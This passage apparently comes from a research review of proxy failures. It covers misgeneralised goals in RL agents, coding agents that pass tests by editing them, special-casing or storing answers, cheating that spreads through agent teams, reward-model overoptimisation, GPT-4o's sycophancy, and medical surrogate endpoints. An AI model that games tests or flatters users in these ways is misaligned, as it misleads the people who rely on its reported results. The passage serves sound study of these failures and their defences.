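Abdel Sadek and colleagues varied the share of distinguishing levels in three maze games, including one in which a mouse looks for cheese that is usually in the top-left corner. In CoinRun, 2% had been enough. With ordinary training, the wrong goal persisted in two of the maze games until about 10% of the levels were distinguishing, while in the third about 1% was enough. Their theory explains why rare exceptions may not help. If the cheese is away from the corner in 1% of levels, an agent that always heads for the corner loses at most 1% of the achievable reward on average, and training may well stop before it removes such a small loss.

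Their remedy is to let a second program choose the training levels, favouring those where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible result. An agent that ignores the cheese falls short in the levels where the cheese is elsewhere, so the program chooses those levels more often. The most advanced version, which calculated the best possible result exactly, prevented misgeneralisation even when only one level in 100,000 was distinguishing. A version that estimated the best result from the agent's own past scores did worse than ordinary training in the game with keys and chests. The method also needs a correct reward in the unusual levels, so it would not have helped with the boat race. Nor can it help if no training level is distinguishing and the program cannot create one.

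Armstrong and colleagues took another approach to CoinRun. Their agent used unrewarded images from the new levels to produce two candidate goals that both fitted its training, getting the coin and reaching the end. A person then chose between two pictures. After this single choice and some further training, the agent collected the coin in 71.70% of levels, up from 59.13%. The method belongs to the company that published the result, and the paper tests it only on this game.

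Researchers have also become better at predicting agents' choices. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 298 agents to find objects of a particular shape and colour in mazes, then trained some of them on a second goal. They offered each agent 276 pairs of objects, most of which it had never seen. The choices were fairly consistent. A single score per object, fitted to some of the pairs, correctly predicted the more frequent choice in about 90% of the others. Agents trained on a second goal were still influenced by the first. Brown and Young also built a simple model that predicts an agent's choices from its training history alone. Although they fitted it only to agents with one goal, it also predicted the choices of agents trained on two goals well.

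This is a forecast in the demanding sense because it specifies the wrong goal before the test. But it has so far worked only for one type of network in one type of maze, and there is reason to doubt that its details will carry over. Brown and Young's agents tended to go by shape rather than colour, whereas Langosco and colleagues' agent, trained to find a yellow line, chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time.

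A forecaster can also inspect the policy. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) describes an agent trained to cross a room with lava and reach a goal, using a small decision tree that people can read as its policy. The tree solved the training room, but its rules showed that it had not learned to look for the goal in general. When the researchers moved the goal and the lava, the agent got stuck, as they had expected. In Langosco and colleagues' terms, that is closer to a failure of capability than to a wrong goal. The agent saw only a three-by-three patch of the room at a time, which keeps the tree small enough to read, whereas the agents in Brown and Young's mazes have 4.8 million parameters.

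## Passing tests as a reward for writing code

Software is harder to check than a game, because nobody can run a program on every possible input. So programmers write tests, which run the code on a few chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. AI developers use such tests to train and score coding agents.

In training, the tests supply the reward. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, call this reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, because a program checks the answer, whereas other methods rely on a model that has learned to predict human preferences. In the set-up of *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026), a language model reads a programming problem and writes a solution, and the reward is

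R = (tests passed) / (tests run).

SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark for scoring agents, has 500 problems from open-source Python projects. According to the research group Epoch AI, an agent receives a report of the problem and the code from before it was fixed, then writes a patch. The patch must pass both the tests that failed before the human fix and the tests that already passed.

### Why a pass means less when the author aims for it

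When a human programmer sets out to fix a problem, the pathway behind a pass is

understanding the problem → correct code → tests pass

Even thin tests are informative here, because somebody who wants the program to work has little reason to write code that works only on the tested inputs. Tests are a symptom of good code and not a cause of it, as Belenky, Itria and Johns (2026), in *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection*, point out. An agent whose training rewarded passes can also get one another way:

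knowledge of the tests → code fitted to the tests → tests pass

The model can write code that recognises the tested inputs and returns the expected answers, or it can edit the tests. It is given the same tasks and tests as before, so these are new ways to get the reward, like the boat's circling in the lagoon.

How much the second path matters depends on how many wrong programs pass. If c is the share of tasks that the author solves correctly, and f is the share of wrong programs that pass anyway, then

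P(correct | pass) = c / (c + (1 − c) × f).

Suppose a human and an agent each solve 70 of the same 100 tasks. Of the human's 30 wrong programs, 3 happen to pass the tests, so 70 of 73 passes are correct (96%). The agent keeps revising its 30 wrong programs until 20 of them pass, though they are still wrong, so only 70 of its 90 passes are correct (78%). Because the tasks are identical, reweighting them by type or difficulty would not reveal the difference. The share of wrong programs that pass, f, depends as much on how the author looks for a pass as on the tests.

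This was foreseeable. According to *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026), research on automatic program repair had shown by 2015 that a patch can pass every test and still be wrong because it fits the tests too closely.

In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) gave agents 30 large tasks, from a small parser to an operating system kernel. The agents could see tests of each feature separately, while hidden tests combined the same features. On one task, writing a compiler, a search program generated many versions and favoured those that passed the most visible tests. An early version was a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The final version only stored the answers to the visible tests, and it passed 97% of those and none of the hidden ones.

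Such deliberate exploits were rare. More often, features worked individually but not together, as in a database program that passed all the visible tests and 35% of the hidden ones. Every model passed nearly all the visible tests. The gap between visible and hidden test scores tended to widen with program size, though size explained only about a fifth of the variation.

Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap reward hacking, which seems too broad. An honest but fallible programmer would also do worse on tests that combine features, and the study had no human programmers for comparison. They also used a different set of tests to evaluate a compiler that an AI model had built under human supervision. It passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the hidden ones, and most of the drop came from accepting invalid programs. The tests used to build it had contained only valid programs, so in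 this case the proxy was incomplete from the start.

### Tasks that nobody can pass honestly

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) changes tests so that they contradict the written specification. In the "one-off" version, one expected answer is wrong. In the "conflicting" version, two tests require different answers to the same question. The researchers instructed models to follow the specification, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if a test was faulty. They therefore count any pass as a violation of these instructions and call it cheating.

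GPT-5, the strongest model tested, cheated on 76% of the 349 one-off tasks and 54% of the 349 conflicting tasks made from SWE-bench. It cheated on only 2.9% of 103 shorter one-off problems from another benchmark. The Claude models mostly cheated by editing the tests, while GPT-5 and OpenAI's o3 used a wider range of methods.

These rates apply only when a task has no honest solution. Such tasks are uncommon but not negligible, as Epoch AI estimates that between 5% and 10% of SWE-bench Verified tasks are wrong, ambiguous or impossible. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) used tasks with an honest solution and found much lower rates, from 0% to 13.9% across 13 models. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero share the same initial training, but R1-Zero's later training relied on reinforcement learning. V3 took forbidden shortcuts in 0.6% of runs and R1-Zero in 13.9%. The later training differed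 in other ways too, and *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) rates the comparison as only suggestive. It also warns against combining rates from different benchmarks into one.

In *Terminal Wrench*, Bercovich, Segal and colleagues (2026) told three frontier models to look for ways to pass tasks without doing the work. Of the 1,860 public benchmark tasks they started with, the researchers confirmed such a way in 331, or 18%. Because the models were told to look for exploits, this figure measures how many tasks can be exploited, not how often agents exploit them.

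Belenky and colleagues connect the resulting 3,632 exploits to the four variants of Goodhart's law. Their study is mainly about a detector, and they assign variants to only four of the eleven kinds of exploit and leave labelling individual attempts to future work. They class empty implementations (2,243 attempts) and faked output (1,071) as extremal, loopholes in the wording (849) as causal, and reading the checker or its answers (529) as adversarial. An attempt can count as more than one kind. "Extremal" is a doubtful label for the two largest groups, because a fake solution that passes gets the same score as a real one, not an extreme score. All four kinds are new routes to a pass, since each produces one without the code the task called for.

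### Passing patches in real projects

Wrong code can also pass without cheating, because tests miss some mistakes. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) ran all of the developers' tests, instead of only those in the files that the human fix had changed, and found that 7.8% of passing patches were wrong. Yu and colleagues wrote new tests aimed at code that the old ones missed and at plausible mistakes. Of 11,041 passing patches from 30 leading agents, 2,184, or about 20%, failed the new tests. The top agent fell to fifth place as its score dropped from 78.8% to 62.2%.

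Agents taking SWE-bench normally can't see the tests that decide their score, so special-casing is unlikely to explain many of these failures. The likelier reason is that developers wrote the tests to check one particular human patch and had no need to anticipate every wrong patch someone else might write.

A project's maintainers, who decide which changes it accepts, may also reject code that passes thorough tests. For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had four maintainers of three projects review 296 patches by AI agents and 47 by humans. The maintainers did not know who had written each patch. They accepted 68% of the human patches, even though all 47 had gone into the real projects years before. They accepted between about a third and a half of the agents' patches that passed the tests. Some of the rejected patches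 did not fix the problem or broke other code, while others were just badly written.

Passing the tests seems to be weaker evidence of quality for agents' code than for humans', which is consistent with a pathway change, but the comparison favours the humans. Their patches were in the sample because a maintainer had already accepted them, often after rounds of comments, while the agents had one attempt and no feedback. METR cautions against comparing the two directly and thinks better prompting could fix many of the problems with the agents' code. The newest model in the study dates from 2025, and later ones may do better.

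### How cheating spreads through a team

Developers increasingly run agents in teams that share their work. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) tested how agents respond when they can see a teammate's false pass. The 17 preregistered experiments used 20,111 agents, mostly copies of one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna. Each agent got an *ImpossibleBench* problem with one faulty test. The rules prohibited special-casing or editing tests, but agents could abort and explain. In the team experiments, agents could open a file of their teammates' earlier code, usually labelled accepted if it had passed the tests and rejected if not.

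| What the agent could see | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing, working alone | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, accepted | 94% |
| An accepted cheat that an audit had later reversed | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had judged, almost always rejecting it | 34% |

The rows come from different experiments, so small differences between them mean little.

There is evidence that cheats in the record spread both because they provide a method and because their acceptance works as permission. Agents copied many cheats that were marked as rejected, which suggests that a working example was enough for some. But lone agents with no example cheated in 30 of 68 cases when the instructions said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Without that sentence in the instructions, agents with an empty record cheated in 4 of 68. The sentence also explains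 why a third of agents in teams cheated in the first round, before they had any teammate's work to copy.

Vaid also placed one cheating agent in networks of 256 agents, where each agent saw the code of six neighbours, with nothing labelled. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Models differed greatly, and Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. That result may not hold elsewhere, since Vaid cites another 2026 study in which an earlier Claude model copied such cheats more often than an OpenAI model did.

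Every pass in these experiments is false, so the group changes only the number of false passes. When faulty tasks are mixed with ordinary ones, it also changes the share of passes that are false. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 tasks have a faulty test and an agent honestly solves 630 of the other 900. If it cheats on 7% of the faulty tasks, 7 of its 637 passes are false, or about 1%. If it cheats on 94%, 94 of its 724 passes are false, or about 13%.

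The group changed only the text given to the agent. The model's weights, the numbers set by training, stayed fixed. For an analyst who logs that text, this is an input shift. But people who test agents one at a time record only the model and the task, and for them the same model behaves quite differently on the same task. Since the rule is to count only what people recorded when they came to rely on the proxy, this is a pathway change.

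This looks more like a new route than an altered mechanism, because 7% of agents already took the route when working alone, and the shared record made it common. The change also faded quickly, whereas readers who have tired of a website's format would not recover so easily. On a second problem with an empty record, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat earlier in the same conversation cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. In the networks, none of the 3,055 agents cheated on the second problem.

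In the team, one agent's accepted work still affects the next agent's choices, a link that a diagram of a lone agent leaves out. If a developer later trained a model on the team's accepted work, the model's weights could change, which would alter the mechanism in the full sense. Vaid leaves open whether that would make the cheating last.

### Hidden tests, stronger tests and review

Hiding the tests prevents cheating that depends on knowing them. In Zhong and colleagues' experiments, it cut cheating to nearly zero but also lowered agents' scores on ordinary tasks, because they could no longer use the tests to find their mistakes. Letting agents read but not edit the tests preserved those scores but still allowed special-casing. Hiding the tests probably helps less in training, where a model can learn what passes from rewards over many attempts, even if it never sees a test. Hidden tests can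 also be as incomplete as visible ones, as SWE-bench shows.

Other measures had large effects in some settings:

| Change | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 can stop and report a faulty task | 54% cheating | 9% |
| GPT-5 gets strict instructions instead of loose ones, on the shorter tasks | 92% cheating | 1% |
| Thaman closes off simple shortcuts, such as access to grading files | about 6.5% of runs with exploits | about 0.8% |
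| Zhao and colleagues show agents tests that combine features, on the database task | 35-point gap | 9-point gap |

The first change had a much smaller effect on Claude Opus 4.1. Vaid's agents had both a strict rule and the option to abort. These measures held the cheating rate to 7% when the agents worked alone, but failed once the agents had seen a cheat accepted.

Stronger tests work best on code written without knowledge of them. Yu and colleagues applied theirs to finished patches and caught many errors. When Zhao and colleagues showed richer tests to the agents, passing those tests became part of the agents' goal, and the results were mixed. The database improved, several other tasks barely changed, and the gap on the compiler task grew by 25 points. Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI warns that tests from real projects can reject correct solutions because they were written for one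 specific change. METR's maintainers found this to be rare in a small sample, where tests rejected a valid patch on 1 of 27 problems.

Review by maintainers comes closest to measuring the outcome developers want, but it takes the human time that tests were meant to save. AI reviewers save that time but are less reliable. The ones Zhong and colleagues tried caught 86% to 89% of cheating on the shorter problems but only 42% to 65% on the SWE-bench tasks, where some accepted a plausible excuse for code that contradicted the specification.

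Vaid's AI reviewer did far better, approving only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record cheated too. After a warning from an honest teammate, 20% of agents cheated if the record gave the cheat no label, but 82% did if it had already been accepted. Vaid therefore recommends that systems accept code only after it has passed hidden tests. Deleting rejected cheats from the shared record might also help, but Vaid did not test this.

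## Learned preference scores for language models

Developers can't run a test, as they would for code, to check whether a chatbot's explanation is clear or its advice sensible, so they show people two answers to the same question and ask which is better. They train a network, the reward model, to predict those choices, and then train the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. Researchers call this procedure reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. The score is a proxy for people's choices, which are themselves a proxy for the quality of the answer.

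### From choices to scores

A reward model takes in a question and an answer and produces a number, s. The usual formula, named after the statisticians Bradley and Terry, turns the difference between two scores into a probability:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B)).

If answer A scores 2 and answer B scores 1, the model predicts that 73% of people would choose A. Whenever somebody chooses B, training raises B's score relative to A's, and it repeats this process over many thousands of comparisons.

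The next stage usually includes a penalty for moving away from the original language model. If c is the strength of that penalty, the ideal result is a model that gives each answer a probability proportional to

(original probability) × e^(s/c).

Suppose the original model pads half of its answers with needless sentences, and the reward model wrongly scores padded answers one point higher. The trained model then pads 73% of its answers with c = 1 and 98% with c = 0.25.

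### Why length earns a reward

Informative answers tend to be longer, and people tend to prefer them:

informativeness → length

informativeness → preference

Length therefore predicts preference, even though padding adds no information. Suppose 50 of 100 answers are informative, and 40 of those are long, compared with 10 of the other 50. A long answer then has an 80% chance of being informative. If training makes the language model pad every answer, all 100 are long but still only 50 are informative, so that chance drops to 50%. Reweighting the questions by topic would leave the forecast at 80%, because the questions haven't changed. Padding is a new way to get a high score, as teaser headlines were a new way to get clicks.

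A reward model that measured informativeness perfectly would not predict preferences any better by also using length. *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (Fokoué, 2026) simulates a model that measures it imperfectly. In the simulation, a hidden common cause raised both content and length, but preference depended only on content. Ordinary regression on length and a noisy measure of content gave length a weight of about 0.53, although its true effect was zero. This false weight improved predictions on the old data because length helped correct errors in the noisy measure. A causal adjustment removed the weight, but only because Fokoué knew in advance that length was the irrelevant variable.

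### How the true score rises and falls

Measuring people's real preferences throughout training would take an enormous number of comparisons. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, instead used a fixed "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters to stand in for people. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its judgements of 100,000 pairs of answers.

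They then optimised GPT-3 language models against the proxies in two ways. Best-of-n sampling draws n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, while reinforcement learning changes the language model itself. Either way, the gold score rose at first and later fell as the proxy score kept climbing. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far the new mix of answers has moved from the original one. The gold score followed

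best-of-n: d × (α − βd)

reinforcement learning: d × (α − β log d),

where α governs the early rise and β the later fall. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the best-of-n score peaks at 1 when d = 2, which means picking the best of about 150 answers. Picking the best of 60,000 gives a gold score of only 0.66.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it remained accurate up to n = 60,000. The formula therefore predicted how the gold score would change, but not which features of the answers would cause problems. Larger proxies had a smaller β and could withstand more optimisation. A penalty for moving away from the original model helped about as much as stopping early, although the researchers warn that this may depend on their settings.

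Gao and colleagues use answer length to illustrate two variants of Goodhart's law. In the causal variant, informativeness makes answers both longer and better, so selecting for length makes them longer without making them better. In the extremal variant, longer answers are better within the range of the training data but not beyond it. They expected causal Goodhart to make the gold score rise more slowly than the proxy, and extremal Goodhart to cause most of the gold score's fall. If that is right, the fall comes mainly from answers unlike any in the training data, and is weak evidence that optimization found a new route to a high proxy score. The experiments did not test this explanation by manipulating length.

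One remedy is to collect new judgements as the language model changes. If a developer retrains the reward model k times at even intervals, and α and β stay the same each time, the formula implies that the final gold score will be βd log k higher.

The gold model cannot reveal errors it shares with its proxies. If both score padding too highly, padding also raises the gold score. The experiment also leaves out any gap between what people choose and what is good for them.

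### The over-agreeable GPT-4o

That gap mattered in April 2025, when ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users. OpenAI finished releasing an update to its GPT-4o model on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

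OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, and this update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The ratings were useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users sometimes favour answers that agree with them. The company believes the ratings and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

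Suppose the primary signal scores a frank answer 1 point above a flattering one, while the ratings put the flattering one 3 points ahead. If the ratings make up 10% of the total reward and the primary signal makes up the rest, the frank answer scores 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.6 higher. If the ratings make up 30%, it scores 0.2 lower, so training favours the flattering answer even though neither signal has become less accurate.

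OpenAI's checks before release did not stop the update. Its standard evaluations looked good, but none of them tracked sycophancy. Users in a small trial seemed to like the new model, but such trials rely partly on the same thumbs-up ratings, so this one was not an independent check on them. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway and later called that decision wrong. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, so this kind of failure was foreseeable, and the testers' impressions were an early sign of it.

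*Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement, attributes the model's sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback. Neither this statement nor OpenAI's later account compares versions of the model trained with and without user ratings, so it is unclear how much of the change in behavior the ratings caused.

### Pairs that break the correlation

If length and quality go together in the data, one solution is to create data in which they don't. Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, do this with a method called Crome. They assume that an answer's true value depends only on a few causal attributes, such as accuracy and relevance, and not on the many spurious ones, such as length and formatting. The method has four steps:

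1. A language model lists the qualities that matter for a given question.
2. It rewrites an answer to make one of those qualities better or worse, while changing as little else as possible. The better version counts as the preferred one.
3. The researchers take two answers and attach both to an unrelated question. Neither answers it, so differences in length or tone shouldn't matter, and the pair counts as a tie.
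4. The reward model trains on the original comparisons and both kinds of artificial pair.

For a tie, with σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x) and Δ the difference between the two scores, training minimises

−½ [log σ(Δ) + log σ(−Δ)].

This is smallest, at 0.69, when the scores are equal. A two-point gap raises it to 1.13, whichever answer is ahead.

The ties matter because a more informative rewrite will often be longer, so the reward model could learn to favour length from the pairs in step 2. In the experiments, every version of Crome with ties did better than the version without them. One version made ties by rewriting the worse answer to match the better one's content while keeping its own style. This comes closer to changing only what doesn't matter, and that version did best on a test with reworded inputs. When ties are made with unrelated questions, a network might learn to ignore length only when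 an answer is off topic.

Srivastava and colleagues also prove that, under idealised conditions, training on such rewrites recovers the true causes of quality. One condition is that no causal attribute affects a spurious one. Length violates this condition whenever making an answer more informative also makes it longer. The proof therefore doesn't cover length bias, the best-known bias, and the case for Crome there depends on its experiments.

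### Changing what the score depends on

Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, change the reward model rather than the comparisons. They split its internal summary of an answer into two parts and calculate the score from the first part alone. They train a second network to predict people's choices from the other part, and adjust the split to make those predictions fail. Another training term requires the two parts together to preserve the original summary.

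It isn't obvious why this should separate causes from mere correlates. Length helps predict people's choices, so a rule that removes predictive information from the second part would tend to push length into the first part, where it affects the score. The method also limits how much information the first part can hold, which may exclude some weaker cues. In the experiments, though, its scores varied much less with length than those of other reward models.

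Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, train a decoder to reconstruct a question from its answer. The decoder learns from four answers to each question. What the four have in common probably reflects the question, while padding and flattery vary and tend to average out. The reconstruction error, e, then enters the training of the reward model:

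P(A preferred to B) = σ(s_A − s_B + k(e_A − e_B)),

where k sets the strength of the correction. If A has the smaller error, the extra term is negative, so the model has to give A a higher score to predict the same choice.

The decoder ranked an original answer above a longer or more flattering rewrite 87.7% of the time. It did no better than chance (48.7%) at telling answers people had preferred from those they had rejected. It seems to measure whether an answer is on topic, and Lu and colleagues warn that a false answer on the right topic can score well. A refusal to help with a dangerous request can look off topic, and their reward model was slightly less accurate than an ordinary one on safety questions (88.2% against 89.7%).

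The table gives the share of pairs in which each reward model scored the better answer higher. RewardBench is a standard collection of such pairs, and its figures are equally weighted averages of four categories. All the models in the table tested on RewardBench use the Bradley–Terry formula and start from the same 9-billion-parameter language model.

| | Ordinary reward model | Best rival method | New method |
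|---|---|---|---|
| Srivastava and colleagues, RewardBench | 79.1% | 83.5% | 85.5% |
| Lu and colleagues, RewardBench | 83.1% | 84.4% | 85.4% |
| Yang and colleagues, dialogue like the training data | 70.6% | 71.1% | 72.3% |
| Yang and colleagues, other dialogue | 59.7% | 60.7% | 62.3% |

Crome's gain over an ordinary reward model is nearly three times Lu and colleagues' gain, but the two methods reach about the same score. Most of the difference in gains comes from the ordinary models, which the two teams trained on different data. On RewardBench, RRM, an earlier method that also adds artificial comparisons, beats Crome by 3 points on the harder chat questions. A version of Crome that compares two answers directly, instead of scoring each one, gets 87.8% overall, against 82.5% for RRM.

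### Irrelevant features that nobody named

Many earlier repairs need a list of biases in advance. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026), for example, describes how to find the neurons that track predefined features such as length and cancel their effect on the score. The method can't correct for a feature missing from the list.

Crome does not need such a list. Srivastava and colleagues tested it on reWordBench, which alters RewardBench in 23 ways that should not affect the ranking, such as paraphrasing or adding irrelevant code. Crome came out ahead on 21 of them. It still lost 19.8% of its accuracy on the altered pairs, compared with 21.5% for RRM, so most of its lead there was already present on the original pairs.

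Yang and colleagues added an irrelevant phrase, "Sure, here is the response:", to 80% of the preferred answers in the training data and 20% of the rejected ones. In the test, the phrase was equally common in both. An ordinary reward model was 11.4 points less accurate than one trained on clean data, while theirs was 1.7 points less accurate, although they had not specified the phrase as a feature to ignore. This is the clearest evidence that one of these methods can handle a feature nobody has identified for it. It is a fairly easy case, though, because the phrase is the same for every question.

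OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains why the company's models began to use goblins and gremlins so often in their metaphors. OpenAI had created a reward for a "Nerdy" personality that users could select. In 76.2% of the datasets the company checked, this reward tended to score answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" above other answers to the same problem. The Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, so goblins came up about 78 times as often in its responses as in others. During training, the mentions also became more common in answers without that personality. A list of biases to check for would probably not have included goblins, and OpenAI found the cause only after users and staff had noticed the odd language.

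A program can search for such features before training starts. *UNMASK* (2026) applies one to a benchmark of human preferences and recovers the known patterns of length and formatting without being given a list of them. In a category about following precise instructions, none of its 95 candidate patterns was significant, which could mean that no bias exists or that the program cannot express it. Another program, *RewardExplainer* (2026), searched 50 pairs of answers and found six possible biases, including polished language and numerical statements of uncertainty. Retraining against them improved three reward models on two tests of bias. Both programs can identify previously unnamed features, but only those that already appear in the data they search.

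Whether preference data can separate relevant features from irrelevant ones depends on what else a researcher assumes. Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025) show in *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* that it is possible in principle, even without measuring the irrelevant features, if answers arise the way their model specifies. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) reply in effect, in *Reward Bias Substitution*, that preference data can't justify such assumptions.

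### What happens under stronger optimisation

On a benchmark, a reward model scores answers that already exist. During training, the language model produces new answers, and the highest-scoring ones shape what it writes next. Srivastava and colleagues ran a test closer to training, using Crome to pick the best of several answers and GPT-4 to judge the picks against those of RRM. When picking from 4 answers, Crome won 28% of comparisons and lost 14%, with the rest tied. When picking from 32, it won 45% and lost 22%. The advantage stayed at about two to one, but picking the best of 32 is mild optimisation, with a KL divergence of about 2.5, whereas Gao and colleagues went up to 10.

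Lu and colleagues tested their method only with best-of-8 sampling, which corresponds to a KL divergence of 1.2. The method made the chosen answers about 3% shorter and raised the length-adjusted win rate from 48.3% to 49.9%. The unadjusted win rate did not change.

Only Yang and colleagues carried out full reinforcement learning, and in mathematics they could check the final answers.

| Reward model used in training | Accuracy at ranking pairs | Correct final answers after training |
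|---|---|---|
| None (the starting model) | – | 66.9% |
| Ordinary | 67.9% | 67.8% |
| InfoRM, an earlier method | 66.1% | 48.0% |
| GoalRM, an earlier method | 68.3% | 72.5% |
| Yang and colleagues | 70.1% | 74.0% |

InfoRM was less than 2 points behind the ordinary reward model at ranking pairs but about 20 points behind after training. Its scores rose while the share of correct answers collapsed. With Yang and colleagues' method, scores and the share of correct answers moved together throughout. However, their method beat GoalRM by only 1.5 points, and in mathematics developers could reward correct answers directly. For dialogue, another language model judged the responses, and it may share some of the reward models' biases.

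Fixing one feature of a model's answers can create a problem with another. Lamparth and colleagues trained a language model against a reward model and subtracted points for length. The average answer shrank from 204 to 170 tokens (words or parts of words), as intended. But the model also expressed more confidence in its answers, and its accuracy on open-ended factual questions fell from 56% to 41%. The same training without the length penalty did not reduce accuracy, so the penalty was responsible. This is probably because hedging takes up space, so a model penalized for length drops its caveats, and reward models tend to score the result as confident.

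Removing the reward for length might also encourage sycophancy. Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 replies by eight language models to people who had described a personal conflict. Other readers had judged those people to be in the wrong. Replies that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter than the others. In the training experiment, however, sycophancy did not change significantly.

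They also prove that no score on a fixed set of answers can distinguish a real repair from one that moves the bias elsewhere, even if the examiner knows the true value of every answer. The same repaired reward model can help or harm depending on which language model a developer trains with it. To check whether a repair is real, developers can train a language model with the reward model from before and after the repair, then compare both answer quality and the features that the repair did not target. None of the 30 published repairs that Lamparth and colleagues surveyed came with all of this evidence. For twelve of them, researchers had shown a gain after optimisation but had not tracked enough other features. Yang and colleagues' length test has a similar gap, since it used preferred answers from the test data rather than answers that their trained language model wrote.

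## How often the pathway is what breaks

Nobody appears to have counted failed proxies systematically, so there is no general figure for how often proxies fail or how often a changed pathway is the reason. The cases in earlier sections can't be used to estimate one, because many of them are well known only because something went wrong.

Of the collections of reward failures described so far, Belenky and colleagues' comes closest to sorting failures by cause, but it labels only some kinds of exploit and can't show how often agents use them. Karwowski and colleagues did measure how often failures occurred, but only the policy changed in their artificial problems, so a change in the mechanism couldn't have caused the failures.

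Two fields have produced partial counts. Medical researchers have counted how many treatments that improved a surrogate also helped patients, but they usually haven't established why the others didn't. Machine-learning researchers have measured why predictions get worse in new places, but nobody was using those predictions as rewards.

### Treatments that improved a surrogate

Between 1990 and 2011, the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the *Lancet* and *JAMA* published 220 cardiovascular trials that had a surrogate as their main endpoint, and 157 of them were positive. Only 59 of the 220 had a later trial that tested the same treatment on clinical outcomes. Of the 44 later trials that followed a positive surrogate result, 24 confirmed it and 20 were negative. Only three of the 15 that followed a negative surrogate result showed a benefit. Negative surrogate results were therefore more reliable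 than positive ones, as in the genetic studies of blood lipids.

The best recent figures for cancer concern accelerated approval, which lets a company sell a drug based on a surrogate while further trials check whether it helps patients. *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs* (Naci, Shahzad and colleagues, 2025) covers 90 uses of cancer drugs that received accelerated approval from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) between 2012 and 2020. By November 2024, 27 had evidence of longer survival, 30 had evidence of no survival benefit, and the effect of the other 33 on survival was unknown. The FDA had converted 51 of the 90 to regular approval, but only 25 of those had been shown to prolong life.

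The failure rate depends heavily on what one assumes about the treatments without a result:

| | Positive on the surrogate | Result on the outcome known | Failed, among those known | Failed, if every unknown one works | Failed, if no unknown one works |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cardiovascular trials | 157 | 44 | 45% | 13% | 85% |
| Cancer drug approvals | 90 | 57 | 53% | 33% | 70% |

"Failed" here means nobody showed a benefit, which is much more common than harm. Naci and colleagues also estimated how many years of life each cancer approval had added, using the latest survival data whether or not the difference was statistically significant. Four of the 90 estimates were negative, and some of those may be due to chance. Three approvals accounted for 68% of all the years gained.

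### Why a missing benefit may not mean a broken pathway

Even when the pathway is sound, a treatment can benefit patients less than expected because it affects the surrogate less than the first trial suggested. In *Comparison of treatment effect sizes from pivotal and postapproval trials*, Wallach, Ciani and colleagues (2018) looked for later trials of drugs that the FDA had approved on surrogates between 2005 and 2012. They found comparable trials for only 27 of 90 uses. For surrogates such as the share of patients who respond, the odds ratio was on average 50% more favourable in the approval trial than in the later one (interval 1% to 123%), based on 12 pairs of trials. For continuous measurements, such as blood pressure, 31 pairs showed no difference on average.

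The effect on the outcome is also usually smaller than the effect on the surrogate, because the outcome has other causes. Sasieni, Brentnall and Duffy (2026), in *Evaluating the basis for use of advanced stage as a surrogate endpoint*, simulated trials of cancer screening, where the surrogate is the number of cancers found at an advanced stage. For bowel cancer they assumed that 65% of patients with advanced cancer and 20% of those with early cancer die of it, and that the two stages are equally common without screening. Out of 100 advanced and 100 early cancers, 65 + 20 = 85 patients then die. If screening catches 20 of the advanced cancers early, and those patients do as well as other early cases, the number of deaths is

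(80 × 0.65) + (120 × 0.20) = 52 + 24 = 76.

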